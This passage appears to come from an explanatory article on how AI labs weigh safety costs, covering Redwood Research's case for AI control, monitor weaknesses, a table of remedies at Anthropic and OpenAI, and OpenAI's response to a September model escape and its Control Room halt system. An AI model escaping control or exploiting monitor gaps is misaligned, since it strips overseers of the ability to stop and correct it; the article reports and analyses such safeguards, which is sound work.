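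For example, suppose a lab will accept a 3% slowdown. It could add network checks that slow work by 1% and a second monitor that slows it by 2%, but not a fully isolated cluster that slows it by 15%, even if the cluster would prevent more harm. Better isolation methods might eventually fit within the 3%. Otherwise, to use the cluster, the lab has to decide that safety is worth a larger slowdown.

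According to Redwood Research, this model works well when valued employees negotiate directly with their employer, for instance by threatening to quit. They know the company well enough to ask for useful measures and check whether it adopts them. The model works less well when management mainly wants to satisfy critics. If those critics are employees who haven't thought carefully about the risks, the company may choose whatever appeases them most easily. A lab might then announce a visible restriction on agents while neglecting duller work, such as checking that its monitors receive every transcript.

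Redwood Research also says that lab staff often complain about impractical suggestions from safety researchers. This claim is anecdotal and comes from an argumentative essay, not a survey of employees. *Ten people on the inside*, an earlier essay by the same author, called for research on safety techniques that companies could implement on a low budget. The author now emphasizes that approach less and pushing companies to accept larger costs more. One reader of the newer essay doubted that low-budget controls would hold up as models get better at hacking, because monitors can have weaknesses too.

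The author still favours AI control, partly because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than alignment. That matters if a company adopts controls mainly to please others, because outsiders can test whether the controls work.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Status | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exit criteria before teams return to earlier work | Anthropic used them in the spring | Most teams met them by early summer, but the wider effort missed evaluations |
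| Researchers rotated into security | Anthropic did this temporarily in the spring | No separate results |
| Central incident response | OpenAI announced its protocol in August | No test of the protocol itself; responders acted quickly in September |
| Safety reviews between stages of development | OpenAI reported these in November | Slower releases, but no published measure of reduced risk |
| Executives who accept delay | OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed work | OpenAI found and repaired flaws during its September pause |

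The evidence of a benefit is most direct for accepting delay, but OpenAI's September pause doesn't show that executives will accept the next delay. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, say they had to make that choice without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind.

The response to the September escape is encouraging, but it is hard to credit to any one reform because OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring. The company has since reported a system called Control Room, which can stop a research workload from producing more model output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff still have to decide to give that order, so making clear who can give it matters more than making the system faster.

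Exit criteria give managers a reason to finish security work before returning to new features. Anthropic's results show that teams completed their assigned tasks, but not how much safer those tasks made the company. Rotating researchers into security could have a longer-lasting benefit if they understand the controls better when they return to their teams. Anthropic could test this by comparing how often teams with and without returning researchers dismiss flags that later prove correct.

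OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances between stages of development. These reviews could catch problems before a model gains wider access, but only if reviewers can say no and don't answer to the people whose project they would delay. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because new abilities emerge as models advance, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The required documents could also become paperwork that satisfies management without changing any decisions.

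Some lab staff are open to delay. Anthropic says many of its employees and some of its senior leaders signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. But the letter doesn't show how readily they would let someone else stop their own experiments.
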